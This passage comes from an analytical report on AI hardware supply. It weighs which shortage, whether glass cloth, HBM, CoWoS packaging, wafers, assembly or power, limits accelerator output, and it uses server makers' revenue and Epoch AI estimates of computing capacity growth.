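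High-bandwidth memory (HBM) was scarce before glass cloth was. A DIGITIMES research note of January 2026 described supply constraints as "extending beyond" HBM to the cloth. Memory makers produce HBM in plants that could otherwise make ordinary memory, so the AI boom also affects people who buy laptops. In March, as memory prices surged, Li noticed that the latest version of an Asus laptop started at NT$63,999, 56% more than the 2024 model's starting price of NT$40,900. Wei suggested in June that PC makers might put less memory in their machines. By September, according to a DIGITIMES headline, Micron was describing long-term deals and custom designs as the memory industry's new pattern. Buyers who sign for several years evidently expect memory to stay scarce, but these reports don't show how many accelerators are waiting for it.

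### Which shortage sets output

Only one of these shortages can be the bottleneck for a given accelerator at a given moment, so Wei's two statements about TSMC can't both be taken at face value. If TSMC could supply only a third of the advanced wafers its AI customers needed, and about 80% of the packaging, many of its CoWoS lines would be idle for lack of chips. But Wei said in July 2026 that packaging was holding his customers back. Either TSMC was giving AI chips priority over other products on its wafer lines, or "three times short" described orders rather than needs.

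The limiting input also differs between buyers. According to TrendForce, an executive at a circuit-board maker told Nikkei that Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Amazon have booked most of Nittobo's premium glass cloth for 2026. Jensen Huang has said of Nvidia's parts that "everything is secured". Glass may therefore be holding back Apple, Qualcomm and smaller AI chip designers while Nvidia waits for packaging. Broadcom, which designs AI chips for cloud companies, has named optical components and circuit boards among its limits, according to EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity*. However, 小島 (2026), in *〈基板向けガラスクロス〉独走する日東紡*, an article in the Japanese business magazine Toyo Keizai, says that glass cloth supply keeps slowing the whole industry's growth.

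Expanding one input can still raise output when another shortage lies behind it. In the earlier example of wafers, memory and packaging, adding a quarter to packaging capacity raised output from 80 accelerators to 90. This 12.5% gain was half of what the new lines could have delivered. The moving shortage is a good reason to discount forecasts based on one input, but it doesn't mean that output will stand still.

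Most of the people describing these shortages sell the scarce goods. Nittobo's net profit rose 84% in the quarter to June 2026. TSMC had record earnings in the third quarter, and *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) cites supply-chain sources who said the company was asserting its bargaining power more openly. Talk of scarcity helps suppliers raise prices and win long contracts. But Nittobo said in August that it planned no further price increases for T-glass, and Wei told TSMC shareholders in June that he didn't want sharp increases. Spending is better evidence than what suppliers say about scarcity or prices. Nittobo has raised its capital budget for the four years to March 2028 from about ¥80 billion to ¥120 billion. It has reason to be careful, because an earlier expansion for 5G phone networks missed its sales forecast until AI demand filled the plants, according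 to Toyo Keizai.

### Orders larger than needs

Inflated orders can make a fixed shortage look as if it were growing. Suppose customers need 100 units and a supplier can make 80. At first they order 100 and receive 80. Next time they order 125, hoping that 80% of 125 will give them 100, but the supplier still makes 80 and fills only 64% of orders. If customers keep adjusting in the same way, orders rise to 156, then 195, then 244. The supplier can then truthfully say that orders are three times what it can make, though customers still need only 100 units.

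The effect can build up along the supply chain. If a chip company, a substrate maker and a laminate maker each add 10% for safety, Nittobo receives orders for 133 units when the chips require 100. The apparent shortage is then largest for the materials furthest from the data center, where the newest bottlenecks keep appearing. Nvidia has approached Nittobo directly, which may reduce this problem because the two can compare actual chip plans. Hachemi said he had never seen Nvidia go straight to a supplier so far upstream.

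Bookings for distant years are the hardest to judge. Rick Tsai, chief executive of the chip designer MediaTek, said in September 2026 that the company had asked TSMC and ASE for more capacity from 2027 through 2029. MediaTek may need all of it, but a customer risks little by requesting capacity unless it pays in advance or can't cancel. Suppliers rarely separate firm contracts from requests in the figures they quote.

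### Evidence that would identify the limit

Seeing which parts pile up would help narrow down which input is limiting production. A buildup of tested GPU dies at TSMC would point to a shortage of packaging, memory or substrates. If finished memory stacks were piling up as well, that would rule out memory. Finished substrates piling up in Kinsus's warehouse would rule out both substrates and glass.

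Nittobo's electronic materials division seems to have sold roughly what it made in the year to March 2026. It produced goods worth ¥61.2 billion at selling prices. Nittobo's revenue target for the division in the following year, ¥77.8 billion, is 27% above the year before, which implies that the division's full revenue had been about ¥61.3 billion. The division's reported sales were only ¥49.3 billion, but that figure leaves out deliveries to sister companies, so the gap between production and reported sales could easily be mistaken for a large stock of unsold glass. The accounts can't show the length of the queue, because Nittobo produces almost entirely to its own forecasts and reports no order backlog.

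The Fukushima plant will help test whether glass is what limits AI chips. If it is, shipments of substrates and accelerators should speed up in the quarters after July 2027, once the new cloth has passed through the laminate makers. If substrates pile up instead, the limit is somewhere else. A rise in accelerator shipments alone would not show that glass was the limit, because TSMC will be adding packaging lines in the same months. Substrate stocks would be better evidence, as would laminate makers' quoted delivery times, which by April 2026 had stretched from the usual eight to ten weeks to more than 20.

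## What server sales and total computing capacity show

The supply of AI servers has grown very quickly despite these shortages. Taiwan's server makers publish monthly sales figures, which show how much equipment they sold while companies upstream were reporting a lack of parts.

Foxconn is the largest AI server maker, with about 40% of the market, according to Focus Taiwan. Its sales shrank in 2023 because demand for the consumer electronics it assembles was weak, but by the second quarter of 2024 AI servers had helped bring sales growth to 19%, Fortune (2024) reported. In the second quarter of 2025, Foxconn's cloud and networking division, which makes servers and network switches, outsold its consumer electronics division for the first time, according to Jon Peddie Research.

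The table combines figures from Foxconn (2025), LatestLY and 黃 (2026), in *鴻海Q3獲利創高、EPS達5.51元！營業利益率也改善 全年展望喊上修*. The last column multiplies total revenue by the division's share.

| Quarter | Total revenue, NT$ trillion | Consumer electronics | Cloud and networking | Cloud and networking revenue, NT$ trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 1.79 | 35% | 41% | 0.73 |
| Q3 2025 | 2.06 | 37% | 42% | 0.87 |
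| Q3 2026 | 3.02 | 29% | 54% | 1.63 |

Foxconn's cloud and networking revenue rose by 88% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while its consumer electronics revenue rose by about 15%. The cloud division accounted for four-fifths of the company's growth.

Wistron and Quanta grew faster. Wistron's third-quarter revenue was about NT$1.15 trillion, 102% more than a year earlier, and its net profit rose 149%, according to DIGITIMES's *緯創3Q26營收獲利雙創高 加碼擴充AI產能* (2026). Quanta's revenue in the same quarter was NT$1.12 trillion. Both companies' sales in the first ten months of 2026 were almost double those of a year earlier, 黃 (2026) reported in *廣達10月營收年增翻倍！前10月突破3.3兆元 緯創緊追在後*.

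Quanta used to be known for laptops, but most of its revenue now comes from other products. In October its laptop shipments fell 36% from the month before, to 2.7 million, while its revenue rose 8.6% to NT$353 billion. Even at a generous NT$40,000 each, those laptops would have brought in less than a third of that revenue.

Revenue growth overstates growth in the number of machines sold, because each generation of AI server costs more than the last. Counting racks avoids this problem, and Foxconn expects to ship more than twice as many AI racks in 2026 as in 2025, according to its results carried by I-Connect007.

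### Whether assembly was ever the limit

That was probably the case for a few months for one product, the GB200 NVL72, Nvidia's liquid-cooled rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs. The trouble began with the chip. In August 2024 Nvidia told investors it had changed a mask, one of the stencils used to print the circuits, to get more working chips from each wafer.

Server makers then had trouble with the racks. Some racks overheated, cooling systems leaked, and engineers found software bugs and bad connections between chips. In May 2025 the Financial Times reported that Foxconn, Wistron, Inventec and Dell had overcome these problems and begun shipping, and that suppliers were testing the racks more thoroughly before delivery. That August, Foxconn forecast that its rack shipments would triple from one quarter to the next.

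New packaging capacity can't explain a jump of that size. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that CoWoS capacity grew by about 17% a quarter in 2025. If racks were about to triple, something other than packaging had been holding them back, and the faults in the racks are the obvious candidate.

Customers may have lost much less computing to the delay than the forecast suggests. Foxconn's cloud and networking revenue rose by only 18% in the quarter when it had forecast that racks would triple. Racks may still have been a small part of the business, or Foxconn may have missed its forecast. The racks may also have used GPUs that would otherwise have gone into eight-GPU servers, in which case the faults mostly changed which machines customers received.

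Assembly is unlikely to be a lasting limit because it is cheap to expand. Foxconn's capital spending in the first half of 2026 was NT$80.9 billion, or 1.7% of its revenue, and that covered everything it makes, including phones and electric vehicles. At that pace it would spend about $5 billion a year, half of what the packaging company ASE is spending. Foxconn's revenue still rose by 35%.

Investors don't seem to think Foxconn owns a scarce resource either. Its shares had gained 4% in 2026 by 12 November, when Taiwan's main index was up 49%, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Foxconn bullish on outlook but warns about supply chain tightness* (2026). Foxconn's gross margin also slipped over the year, from 6.35% to 6.02%, although a company with scarce capacity can usually raise its prices. (The margin is weaker evidence than the share price. Foxconn's finance chief explained in 2025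 that the high price of AI servers dilutes it, and operating profit rose faster than revenue.)

Foxconn is building plants in Mexico and Texas to make AI servers for Nvidia, and it also plans to expand in Wisconsin, Ohio and California. It says the US expansion is a response to American demand for local production. In April 2025 Nvidia said that Foxconn's plant in Houston and Wistron's near Dallas would begin volume production in 12 to 15 months, about half the time a chip plant takes. The new plants may partly replace Taiwan's server shipments to the United States, which Nikkei Asia's Hideaki Ryugen reported on that year. They can raise the world's output of AI servers only if the supply of accelerators also grows.

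Foxconn's chairman, Young Liu, said in November 2026 that supplies of chips, memory and some key components were tight. He expected new capacity to ease the bottlenecks gradually, but thought demand would still exceed supply in 2027. Liu heads an assembly company, so he has little reason to name assembly as the problem, but the low spending and the flat share price also suggest that it wasn't.

### How fast total capacity is growing

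Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) adds up the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter. Since 2024 that quarterly figure has grown about 2.5-fold a year, or doubled every nine months. In 2023, when Nvidia's H100 arrived, it grew roughly sixfold. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant, and Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of its quarter in July.

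Growth has been very fast despite the shortage, partly because packaging capacity expanded. Drawing on published estimates, Epoch AI puts CoWoS capacity at 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000–40,000 a year later and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. At the midpoints of these ranges, capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. If computing power grew by a factor of 2.5 in 2025, each CoWoS wafer must have provided about a third more computing power, mainly because newer chips are faster.

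Foxconn's outlook for 2027 implies that chips will have to keep improving for total computing capacity to keep doubling every nine months. The company expects "high double digit" growth in rack shipments, slower than in 2026. If that means 80%, and other server makers' shipments grow about as fast, the average rack would need 1.4 times as much computing power as in 2026 to sustain the doubling.

Epoch also estimates that the four largest AI chip designers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, together used more than 90% of CoWoS capacity and of HBM by value in 2025, but only about 12% of the most advanced wafers. Epoch concludes that packaging and memory were the main bottlenecks that year, because TSMC could have moved wafers to AI from phones and PCs, while other buyers used very little CoWoS or HBM that could be redirected.

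This argument is stronger for packaging than for memory. Epoch compares the designers' use of CoWoS with an estimate of what TSMC could produce, so a share above 90% means that the lines were nearly full. For HBM, it uses Micron's estimate of the size of the market. Almost all HBM goes into AI chips, so their designers would buy most of it even in a glut, and their high share is weak evidence that memory was scarce.

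The 12% figure is plausible. Epoch estimates that chips shipped in 2025 used about 600,000 CoWoS wafers and 3.2–3.5 million advanced wafers. By the earlier count, a CoWoS wafer of B200s uses the dies from about half an advanced wafer. At that rate, the CoWoS wafers would need the dies from about 300,000 advanced wafers, or about 9% of the total. Allowing for defective dies would raise that share.

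It also helps explain how the shortage could spread to wafers so soon. If AI's use of advanced wafers doubled each year and total output stayed the same, AI's share would rise from 12% to 48% in two years. In a separate FAQ, Epoch AI describes wafers, packaging and HBM as all tight since 2023. For wafers, that is hard to reconcile with TSMC's account that its factories were underused that year.

### How long a short delivery delays a buyer

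Suppose a buyer wants 100 units of computing power a quarter and gets 80, in line with the 80% of needs that Mark Liu said TSMC could meet in 2023. Its supply has to grow by 25% to reach 100, which takes 2.9 months if supply doubles every nine months. If the buyer's needs grow at the same rate, its supply will stay about three months behind them.

For a buyer who receives a fraction f of each order, the delay in months is

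9 × log₂(1/f)

| Share of each order delivered | Delay in months |
|---|---|
| 80% | 2.9 |
| 50% | 9 |
| 25% | 18 |
| 10% | 30 |

The calculation assumes that supply keeps growing at its present pace, that the buyer keeps the same share of it, and that a faster chip is as good as a larger number of slower ones. If supply took 18 months to double, the buyer who gets 80% would be almost six months behind, compared with about six weeks at the 2023 pace.

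The assumption of a constant share fits Nvidia better than any other company. When TSMC could process about 8,000 CoWoS wafers a month, Nvidia and AMD used 70% to 80% of them and Broadcom about 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD and Nvidia GPUs Consume Lion's Share of TSMC's CoWoS Capacity*. Some 20 other chip designers shared the rest, an average of 40 to 80 wafers a month each. A small designer could wait years if larger customers took most of the new capacity.

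Nvidia has since booked 800,000 to 850,000 CoWoS wafers for 2026, according to a DIGITIMES report cited in Wccftech's *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC’s Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead*. That is about a third more than Epoch's estimate of the world's supply for chips shipped in 2025. TrendForce, in I-Connect007's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race*, says Nvidia foresaw the shortage and reserved wafers, packaging, glass cloth, substrates and memory early. Google, despite its size, was slower to secure key components, and shortages held back its growth.

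Nvidia built this position under Jensen Huang, who resigned as chief executive on 12 November 2026. Finance chief Colette Kress took over as interim chief executive while the board looks for a permanent successor, according to Nvidia. The company's new chair expects operations and customer commitments to continue without interruption.

AI computing power is also unevenly distributed among the companies that use AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A startup can avoid the wait for hardware by renting from one of these companies, if it has spare capacity.

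### Orders placed for fear of a ban

The delay calculation also assumes that orders reflect what buyers need at the time. They may not if buyers place duplicate orders or respond to politics. In 2025 Cheng reported for Nikkei Asia that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had sought about a million H20 chips before US restrictions took effect. The H20 was a less powerful accelerator that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with earlier export rules.

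These orders were different from the inflated ones that Wei worries about, since the Chinese companies presumably wanted every chip but ordered early. Suppose a company uses 250,000 accelerators a quarter and, expecting a ban, orders a year's supply at once. Its demand appears to have quadrupled. If its supplier can deliver only the usual 250,000, the company has every chip it needs for that quarter, but because it received only 25% of its order, the table above would put it 18 months behind. If no ban comes, it may order nothing for the next nine months.

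In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a license to sell H20 chips to China. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, the dataset behind its estimates of each designer's share, has to adjust for write-downs like this one, because the chips used wafers, packaging and memory without reaching the customers they were made for.

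### Power and data centers

A buyer that receives only some of the chips it ordered can still use those, but a missing grid connection can leave a whole building of servers idle until the power arrives. In late 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company had chips in stock that it couldn't plug in because it lacked buildings with power. More CoWoS capacity would not have helped Microsoft at that time.

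In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI chips had the computing power of over 15 million H100s and needed more than 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. The biggest builders have still found ways to keep up. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power in a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is faster than the growth in new chips. These records reflect the best-prepared companies, though, and an ordinary site may wait much longer for its power connection.

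Money could also limit expansion. In June 2026, Epoch calculated that capital spending by the same five cloud companies was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, according to the summary in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. They would then have to borrow, raise capital or draw on savings to keep expanding at the same rate.

Some server deliveries may already be delayed on the buyers' side. Quanta's revenue fell by 23% in September 2026, and 三立新聞網's *9月營收月減23% 法人卻喊「這大廠」目標價400元！關鍵原因曝光* attributes the drop to project schedules and to cloud customers taking deliveries more slowly. Customers short of computing power don't usually leave finished servers at the factory, so their buildings may not have been ready, or they may have been waiting for Nvidia's new Vera Rubin racks. Supply of those racks was also limited in the fourth quarter, according to DIGITIMES's *4Q26伺服器出貨續強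 Vera Rubin供應受限、Arm架構CPU成主角* (2026), which still forecast a 5.5% rise in shipments of all kinds of servers. Quanta's sales partly recovered in October, and Foxconn expected its own rack shipments to grow strongly through the end of the year.
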